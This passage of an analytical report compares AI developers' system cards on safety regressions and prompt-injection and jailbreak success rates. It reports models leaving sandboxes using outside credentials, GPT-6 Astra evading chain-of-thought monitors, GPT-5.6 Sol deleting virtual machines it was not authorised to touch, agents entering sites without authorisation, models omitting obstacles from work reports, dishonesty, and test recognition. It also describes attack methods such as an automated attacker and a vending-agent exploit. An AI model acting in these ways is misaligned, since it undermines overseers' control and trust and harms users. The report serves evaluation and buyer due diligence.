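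In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5. These figures concern the risk of a model leaving its test environment on its own initiative and don't measure how either model handles an attacker's instructions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* reports that Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work, so it remains the relevant model for most customers.

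Anthropic still uses Opus 4.8 to answer cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, according to Help Net Security. A company that bought the newest model may therefore get some of its answers from the one that Anthropic reported as easier to attack than its predecessor. A company whose agents do security work should ask whether this fallback also applies in the middle of a task, and which safeguards are on when it does.

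## OpenAI's system cards from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI was reporting declines in its own models well before Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 card. The card for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, reported that o3 made up facts more often than its predecessor, o1. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it compares each new model with the one it replaces "to understand the progression of safety", so it compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 and its main chat version with GPT-4o.

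Later cards follow the same structure, but the way OpenAI reports bad results varies between cards. It explains some declines in a sentence and shows others only as a lower number in a table.

### GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers two versions of the model, Instant for quick conversation and Thinking for harder problems. OpenAI reports that the Thinking version regressed on self-harm prompts that include images. It also reports "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and says it is working on improvements in all of these areas.

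OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October releases of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August release on every measure in the table but did slightly worse than the October release on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). A reader who saw only the August comparison would have missed these regressions.

OpenAI also compared these results with early measurements from live ChatGPT use. On emotional reliance, the Thinking version did slightly worse than its predecessor in the test, which consists of long and difficult conversations, but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. So a decline in a worst-case test may not show up in ordinary use.

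The addendum contains no prompt-injection test. Later cards include one for connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. GPT-5.1 Thinking scores 0.649 on that test, meaning that about 35% of the attacks succeeded. A company connecting the model to its email in November 2025 could not have learned this from the addendum.

### GPT-5.5 and the connectors test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on April 23, reports one prompt-injection test, which uses known attacks delivered through connectors. GPT-5.4 Thinking had a robustness score of 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so 0.2% of attacks succeeded against the old model and 3.7% against the new one, about 18 times as many. Yet the score fell by only 3.5%, and both scores look close to perfect.

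The multiple of 18 is imprecise because OpenAI rounds its scores to three decimals. The true failure rate could be 0.15% to 0.25% for GPT-5.4 and 3.65% to 3.75% for GPT-5.5, so the ratio could be as low as 15 or as high as 25. OpenAI doesn't state the number of attacks, but if each counts once, as a success or a failure, a failure rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400. With 400 independent attacks on each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the observed difference of 3.5 points, unless the test repeats a small number of attacks many times.

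OpenAI prints the two scores without comment, though it discusses declines elsewhere in the same card. For example, it investigated a low score on hateful content and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had not framed the connectors result as a regression. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the analysis inadequate and argued that the older model's score of 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. That objection applies equally to good and bad scores, since the test uses only known attacks.

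The jailbreak results are harder to use. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI improved the test by replacing its fixed set of jailbreaks with attackers that adapt over several messages. But it shows the GPT-5.5 result only as a chart and doesn't say whether the model did better or worse than its predecessor. Thezvi read the chart as a slight regression.

### The same model with different scores in July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, no longer shows the connectors regression reported eleven weeks earlier, and gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000 on connectors. It also covers three new models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The table converts all the scores into the share of attacks that succeeded.

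| Model | Connectors, April card | Connectors, July card | Search and function-calling, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 35.1% | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.9% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.1% | 10.3% |

OpenAI usually cautions that scores for earlier models "may vary slightly" between cards, but a change from 3.7% to zero is not slight. OpenAI may have made GPT-5.5 more robust after release, or something may have been wrong with the April test, and the card doesn't show which. The 18-fold increase in the April card may therefore not apply to the GPT-5.5 that customers were using in July.

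The last column covers stronger attacks that arrive through web search and through function calls, in which the model uses other software. GPT-5.4 Thinking looks almost immune to attacks through connectors, but nearly a third of the stronger attacks succeeded against it. GPT-5.5 has no score on this harder test, so a company upgrading from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 had no comparison between them.

Other GPT-5.5 scores also changed. OpenAI runs long conversations between the model and simulated users in difficult situations, and measures the share of the model's messages that break OpenAI's policies.

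| Conversations about | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.5% | 1.9% | 18.0% | 0.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.5% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Self-harm | 2.3% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 14.4% |

On mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy a twentieth as often as GPT-5.5 according to GPT-5.5's July score, but about half as often according to its April score. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to three decimal places in both cards, which suggests that OpenAI reused them and retested only GPT-5.5.

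The self-harm row is the most worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly worse than the July GPT-5.5, but it broke policy about six times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI changed its grading between the two cards and didn't rescore the older models, part of that increase could come from the grading change. OpenAI does not comment on the row, though in the same card it acknowledges that the GPT-5.6 models did worse on gore.

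### Small declines across several Instant models

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline, as may have happened with the Instant models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 4, 2026) compares four generations. The table gives the share of unsafe responses to deliberately difficult prompts and, in the last row, the share of connector attacks that succeeded.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
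|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7% |
| Hate and harassment | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Prompt injection through connectors | 43.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

OpenAI tested the changes from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 with a paired test (the exact McNemar test). It found statistically significant declines on gore and sexual content and marked both with an asterisk, a practice other developers would do well to copy. The rise from 15.5% to 19.0% on content involving minors was not statistically significant, but the rate has risen in every generation since GPT-5.1 and is now two and a half times as high. OpenAI did not test that longer change, and readers can't test it themselves because the table omits the number of prompts.

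These figures describe the model without OpenAI's additional safeguards. In ChatGPT, the company adds protection against graphic sexual content and applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18.

GPT-5.2 Instant, the second model in the table, did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on gore and hate but far better on prompt injection. An overall verdict of "safer" or "less safe" would therefore have been of little use to anyone choosing between them.

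OpenAI also acknowledges in this card that GPT-5.5 Instant resists jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.3 Instant. It calls the result "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test, and it repeats the phrase in the GPT-5.6 card. The caution is reasonable, since this score becomes noisier as attempts increase. But by September, OpenAI was calling a result that favoured GPT-6 Astra "promising evidence", although the test's description was much the same. Unless the test improved a great deal in those four months, OpenAI is more cautious about bad results than about good ones.

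### Direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6

On August 3, OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks, which come from the user, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

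The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, rewarding it when it got them to break a higher-priority instruction. In an earlier OpenAI comparison with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. A low success rate for such a strong attacker is therefore better evidence of robustness than a perfect score on known attacks. However, OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so Sol had been trained on attacks from the same model that tested it.

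The direct and indirect rates probably differ because indirect attacks are harder to spot. When a user tells the model to ignore the application's rules, the conflict is obvious, and developers can train the model on which side has priority. In an indirect attack, the same instruction to forward a file could be legitimate in one email and malicious in another. The two rates also come from different test environments, so the 75-fold ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous indirect attacks are.

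The averages also hide large differences between techniques, and attackers who know which ones work won't choose at random. GPT-Red discovered a direct attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which, judging by its name, seems to imitate the model's own reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. Even a 5% success rate would be a hundred times Sol's average for direct attacks.

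The models' ranking also changed, with Luna the easiest of the three to attack on the July search and function-calling test and the hardest on the August indirect test. The differences are small on both tests, and a buyer shouldn't use them to choose between Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in one of its offices. GPT-Red got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

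### GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI fairly calls this September change "a substantial improvement", but it did not comment on the connectors result in April, which worsened by almost the same factor.

OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, as it had with Sol, and used GPT-Red evaluations for this test. Gray Swan's results are a useful check because an outside company collected the attacks. On 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% against Sol to 8.5% against Astra. The two tests count attempts differently, so their improvement ratios should not match exactly. OpenAI says safeguards were enabled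 for Astra but doesn't say whether they were for Sol, so it is unclear how much of the Gray Swan improvement comes from the model itself.

OpenAI dropped the connectors test and the search and function-calling test from this card, saying that recent models have saturated them. This is true of connectors, but in July, attacks in the search and function-calling test still succeeded against Sol 9.0% of the time. OpenAI gives no score for Astra. Astra may well have scored close to perfect, but customers whose agents search the web can't check.

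OpenAI reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, both from fixed prompts and from attackers that adapt over several messages. The result against adaptive attackers is stronger evidence because those attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

The clearest regression in the Astra card is that the model is harder to oversee. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Astra is better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI reports this in the safety overview at the top of the card. This matters to customers because OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use in their deployments, and Astra might evade that monitoring too.

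### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a planned update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done. *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's version of an AFP report, attributes the statement to Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, and adds that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects.

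The statement describes the type of failure but includes no failure rate, no comparison with GPT-6 Astra and no threshold that the model missed. It also does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. The decision is good evidence that poor results on internal safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, even when the model has commercial value, but buyers cannot learn from it how poor the results have to be.

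The release of GPT-5.6 Sol makes that question harder to answer. In the July card, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though at low absolute rates. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them in one place, it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI released Sol anyway, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra for what seems like a similar fault. OpenAI may have become stricter because, by then, its agents had entered government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. The previous Astra model had also stayed within limits much better than Sol, so GPT-6.1 Astra had a higher standard to meet.

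Every developer's system cards are subject to a selection effect. They describe models the company decided to release, so the regressions in them are ones it was prepared to accept, and the models with the worst results may never get a card.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, along with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with the models' better documents, their benchmark scores and their lower prices. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He credits the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

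Adjusting a refusal boundary presumably makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. This can reduce the harm from a jailbreak without making the model better at recognising one. It may also affect legitimate customers, especially those doing security or biological research, who should test their ordinary requests before upgrading. The card also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had cited poor communication about completed work as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so this problem persisted.

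### Cards that change after release

OpenAI publishes its system cards and later additions on its *Deployment safety* website, which it says is meant to share how deployed models perform in evaluations. The site's list of latest entries includes an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but no card for GPT-6.1 Astra, though the list is short and may be incomplete.

A buyer may need several documents to follow one model. OpenAI first described GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to the Astra card on September 22. It then published an update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October, and another on Luna on October 29. OpenAI also added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day reads more outside material than a chatbot, so customers who use dots should read that appendix before relying on the card's original results.

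OpenAI sometimes changes a model without changing its name. An August 6 update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version. OpenAI labels the two versions by month in the card, but a contract or security review that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either. A company that uses both ChatGPT and Codex may have been running two versions with different safety results.

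New tests can also reveal weaknesses in a model that has not changed. On July 9, the GPT-5.6 card reported a perfect connectors score for Sol. It did not report until August 3 that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Sol succeeded. In September, the Astra card included new tests that used Sol as the baseline. In one of them, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of the rate in normal use. But it is far above the 3.77% in Sol's own card, and customers still using Sol had to read its successor's card to find it.

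## Google, xAI, Meta and the vendors that publish few safety figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough rates for a reader to check their summaries against their tables. Google, xAI and Meta give buyers less information. Google's cards mostly report how much a rate has changed since an earlier model, but not the earlier model's rate. xAI's card for Grok 4 reports rates but includes no earlier model for comparison.

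### Gemini 2.5 Flash and changes without rates

In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two of its own automated safety tests. Briefly's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives the declines as 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with an image. Both tests measure how well the model follows Google's content rules, so they don't directly measure resistance to prompt injection.

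Google blamed part of the decline on false positives, acceptable answers that the test wrongly flagged. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, Google also conceded that the model sometimes broke the rules when a user explicitly asked it to, and described a "tension" between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to policy. Such a tension is plausible, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow more of the bad ones. But buyers can't tell from Google's explanation how much of the decline was real.

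Both numbers are changes from an older model's score, not failure rates. In later cards, Google describes such scores as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which means percentage points. If the 2025 figures are also in points, at least 9.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in the image test broke the rules, because the older model's rate can't have been below zero, but the true rate could have been 10% or 50%.

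The starting rate matters a great deal. In both of these invented cases, the failure rate rises by 4 points.

| | Low starting rate | High starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 30% |
| New model | 5% | 34% |
| Extra failures per 1,000 prompts | 40 | 40 |
| Failures compared with the old model | 5 times as many | 1.13 times as many |
| 95% margin on the difference, 500 prompts per model | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

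Both cases add the same number of failures. In the first case, a rare problem has become a regular one, and a review team that could handle 10 incidents now faces 50. In the second, the old model already failed almost a third of the time, and the change could easily be chance. The margin of error depends on the rates, so a reader who has only "4 points" can't tell whether there was a regression, even if Google also stated the number of prompts.

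### Small declines in Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google kept this format as the scores improved. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a text safety score 3.1 points lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, where lower is better, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further drop of 3.9 points from Gemini 3 Flash. These changes can't be added to the earlier 4.1-point regression to compare Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns in a later card that results from different cards are not directly comparable. Following several generations on one scale revealed the slow decline in OpenAI's Instant models, but readers can't do this with Google's cards.

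The later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), compares the model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on five automated measures.

| Measure | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 points (lower is better) | Worse |
| Safety in several languages | −0.48 points (lower is better) | Better |
| Image safety | None | Same |
| Tone of refusals | −0.47 points (higher is better) | Worse |
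| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 points (lower is better) | Worse |

Google says the model performs "similarly", which may be fair for changes of about a point. However, it got slightly worse on both text safety and unjustified refusals, so a common explanation from developers, that one measure declined because the other improved, doesn't apply.

Google's staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that they were "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. This suggests that few were severe violations, though answers that weren't egregious could still have broken the rules. It doesn't explain the increase unless the automated grader wrongly flagged the new model more often than the old one.

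Google is far more open about capability. The same card lists scores on 18 capability benchmarks, usually next to those of Gemini 3.6 Flash and several competitors. Google DeepMind recommends the model for "agentic workflows", yet the card includes no attack success rate for prompt injection. In the card, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the testing approach and safety policies, and promises a fuller safety report "shortly". Customers who adopted the model on release day had to decide without that report.

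Frequent releases make this harder. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. At that pace many customers will skip a version, and a card that compares a model only with the previous one won't give them a comparison with the version they are using.

### What Google has published on prompt injection

Google measures attack success rates. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attacker that writes hidden instructions, observes the response and refines them, then tries the finished instructions on conversations it hasn't seen. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can because weak attacks reveal little.

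*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini in this way. SecurityWeek reports from the paper that attackers who adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences did better in 16 of 24 cases. Google used the work to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it claimed increased resistance to prompt injection without giving a figure. Its advice to business customers is similarly general. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* warns that "motivated attackers may still succeed" with jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is true of every vendor's models.

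More information is available for Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship that Google opened to the public in October 2026. Google calls it its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, states that the model followed hidden instructions in only 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. Argon has also done well in an outside test.

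If 0.7% is the share of single attempts that succeed, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once about half the time. But the news report doesn't explain what a "case" is, which surface was tested, or which safeguards were in place.

Buyers can start with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies a model card. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Thezvi counts 217 pages in the report and 14 in the card. He welcomes the length but complains that he often "had no way to tell" what the scores meant. He quotes Google's finding that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests" of prompt injection, but also its looser statement that the model resisted attacks "in most test scenarios".

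His more serious complaint is that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He finds this clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose the sycophancy rate were 12% for 3.1 Pro, 5% for 3.8 Flash and 8% for Argon. Argon would then be an improvement on 3.1 Pro but a regression from 3.8 Flash. Either model is a defensible baseline, since 3.1 Pro is the earlier large model and 3.8 Flash the more recent release, but switching between them from measure to measure is harder to defend. Google could have avoided the problem by including a column for each model.

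Thezvi also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. If Argon behaves better when it recognises a test, any of these figures would be too optimistic, though he finds evidence both for and against the idea that it does.

Google has become more open about safety since early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising governments that it would publish such information. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the documents were "forthcoming", but there was still no card a week later. When one appeared, a governance expert called it "meager", and Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in the month it launched the model. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to safety for Argon in *Developing Gemini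 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, the day the company updated that model's card.

### xAI's figures for Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has only seven pages of text, but it includes an attack success rate for prompt injection. The table shows the main results for the version that businesses reach through the programming interface.

| Test | What xAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
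| Harmful requests | Share the model answered | 0% |
| The same, with a user jailbreak | Share the model answered | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | Share the model answered | 1% |
| AgentHarm | Share of harmful agent tasks the model went along with | 14% |
| AgentDojo | Share of hijacking attacks that succeeded | 2% |
| MASK | Share of questions on which the model contradicted its own belief | 43% |
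| Sycophancy | Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 7% |

AgentHarm and AgentDojo are public benchmarks for agents. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and xAI reports the result without any jailbreak. Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request in conversation but complied with about one in seven when it had tools. A buyer who saw only the conversation result would have badly misjudged how safe the model was as an agent.

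In AgentDojo, malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its task, for example to send an email or leak private data. The 2% rate looks good, with some reservations. xAI rounds to two decimals, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%. It also doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had or whether the attacks adapted to Grok. xAI measured the rate with its own protective instructions in the system prompt. It says these greatly reduce successful attacks, but gives no figure without them. Businesses usually write their own system prompt, so they need to know whether xAI's instructions stay in place. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that xAI adds a fixed safety prefix for that model's API customers.

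MASK tests honesty by putting the model in a situation where lying would be useful, asking separately what it believes, and comparing the two answers. Grok 4's two answers conflicted on 43% of the questions, even though xAI had added an instruction to be honest. This result probably matters more than the 2% to a company that wants Grok to write to customers under commercial pressure.

xAI admits in the card that earlier Grok models showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and were susceptible to hijacking. That is unusually blunt, but the card has no figures for those models. A customer upgrading to Grok 4 could learn that resistance to hijacking had improved, but not by how much.

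Buyers moving on from Grok 4 face the same gap. To find out whether a later Grok is less honest or more sycophantic, they have to compare its card with the 43% and 7% above, after checking that xAI kept the same questions, grader and system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, groups its safety tests under malicious use and loss of control. The model can run in more than one mode, including with several agents, so buyers should check which mode produced the figures they rely on.

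### A figure for Meta's guardrail

Meta's clearest attack figure comes from LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail, which is a safeguard supplied as separate software. Meta reported that it reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, a cut of about 90%.

This is useful evidence that a guardrail can help, but the 1.75% is a result for the guardrail and the tested agent together, not a safety score for a Meta model. The percentage reduction may not carry over to other models, because a more robust model already stops the obvious attacks, and those that get past it may also be the hardest for a guardrail to detect.

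LlamaFirewall's 1.75% result does not show that it performs better than Grok 4, which scored 2% on the same benchmark. The models and protections differ, and the gap is smaller than the possible rounding error in xAI's figure.

Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and that safety experts had criticised it too. Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its newer model, Muse Spark. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Samadi's standard is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For a buyer of Muse Spark, that means looking for a rate measured on the model itself and another measured with the product's safeguards.

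### How complete documentation is across the industry

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. In the text, the researchers report that about 65% of cards covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 20% covered interpretability. Interpretability is the only category with a stated percentage below half, although they write in a chart caption that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%". Their finding that many cards mention safety without going into detail is better supported.

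One study had three AI models score the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The method rewards covering a topic, and a high score is little evidence that a buyer can use the results. Jailbreaks count for 4 points out of 100 and adversarial robustness for 2, so a developer could publish nothing on either and still score 94. No item specifically rewards comparing a model's safety results with its predecessor's.

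*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Customers can download open-weight models and run them themselves. Of the 500, 498 had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy.

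The 75.2% figure probably overstates how much usable safety information the cards contain. The study relied heavily on counting safety-related keywords, and a card can score on those with a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues found that such warnings often come without a test method, observed failures or the conditions under which safety breaks down. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so buyers still need to read the card for a widely downloaded model. The gaps matter more for open-weight models because customers who run them also have to supply the safeguards.

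The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers on information they supplied themselves, according to Mamirov and colleagues. This method can reveal facts that a web search would miss, but it depends on the developers' cooperation.

### What a missing figure tells a buyer

A missing figure can hide a real weakness, as customers of earlier Grok models could see once xAI described those models' susceptibility to hijacking in the card for their successor. But it doesn't show that the developer skipped the test or got a bad result. Google was measuring attack success rates against Gemini in 2025, yet its August 2026 card for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives none. A developer may also have reasons other than a bad result for leaving a figure out.

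When a card omits a safety figure, buyers can't set a limit on the risk or detect a regression from the card alone. They should check the longer safety report and later updates before concluding that no figure exists, and then ask the vendor. This is a simple request for Google's relative scores, because Google calculated each change by subtracting one model's score from another's on the same test and so already has both numbers.

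## Independent tests of the same models

Outside tests can fill some of the gaps in developers' cards. OpenAI's July card gave no score for GPT-5.5 on the harder prompt-injection test. Two weeks later, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reported results for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 20.8% chance of success against GPT-5.5, 20.0% against Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0% against Opus 5. On this measure, upgrading from GPT-5.5 to Sol made almost no difference.

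A buyer may hesitate to trust a figure for OpenAI's model that comes from a competitor, even when a third company built the test. It therefore matters who ran an outside test and what they sell.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with little resistance when asked for help with terrorist attacks or drug synthesis. OpenAI found Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own models. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of made-up facts. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. These models are now old, but Anthropic's finding on o3 is still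 a good example of a believable result, because the company had good reason to prefer the opposite one.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports two tests that Cisco's threat research team ran on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received the same 2,006 prompts, 30,090 in all, and the attacker got one reply to each. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could rephrase or escalate after a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

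| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded 3.6 times as often against Amazon's Nova Micro as against Gemini 3 Pro, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 2.4 times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Nova Micro. Nova 2 Lite ranks sixth of these nine models in the first column, but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15.

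The improvement in the Nova models looks odd. An attacker with a whole conversation could open with a prompt that works on its own, so extra turns should never help the defender. The improvement probably arises because the two tests use different attacks. Cisco chose its single prompts partly for their high success rates, while the conversations follow their own strategies. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both persistence and the difference in attacks, so GPT-5.4's ninefold increase shouldn't be attributed to persistence alone.

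The multi-turn rate is also a share of attacks, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Conley and Chang don't report the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded. For GPT-5.4, it would be about 74% if the attacks succeeded independently, or about 25% if the successes all fell in the same conversations.

The study also shows that a newer model can look safer in one test and unchanged in the other. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the success rate of single-turn attacks fell by 2.0 percentage points, a relative drop of 42% and well outside the margin of error of about 1.2 points. The success rate of multi-turn attacks rose by 1.2 points, well within the margin of at least 5.5 points.

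Claude Opus 4.6 may have regressed from Opus 4.5. Its multi-turn rate was 16.20%, five points higher. With an average of 466 attacks per model, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 points if every attack is independent. But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if each conversation counts as one result, the margin is nearly 10 points. Claude Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 12.97% for version 4.5 to 13.36% for version 4.6.

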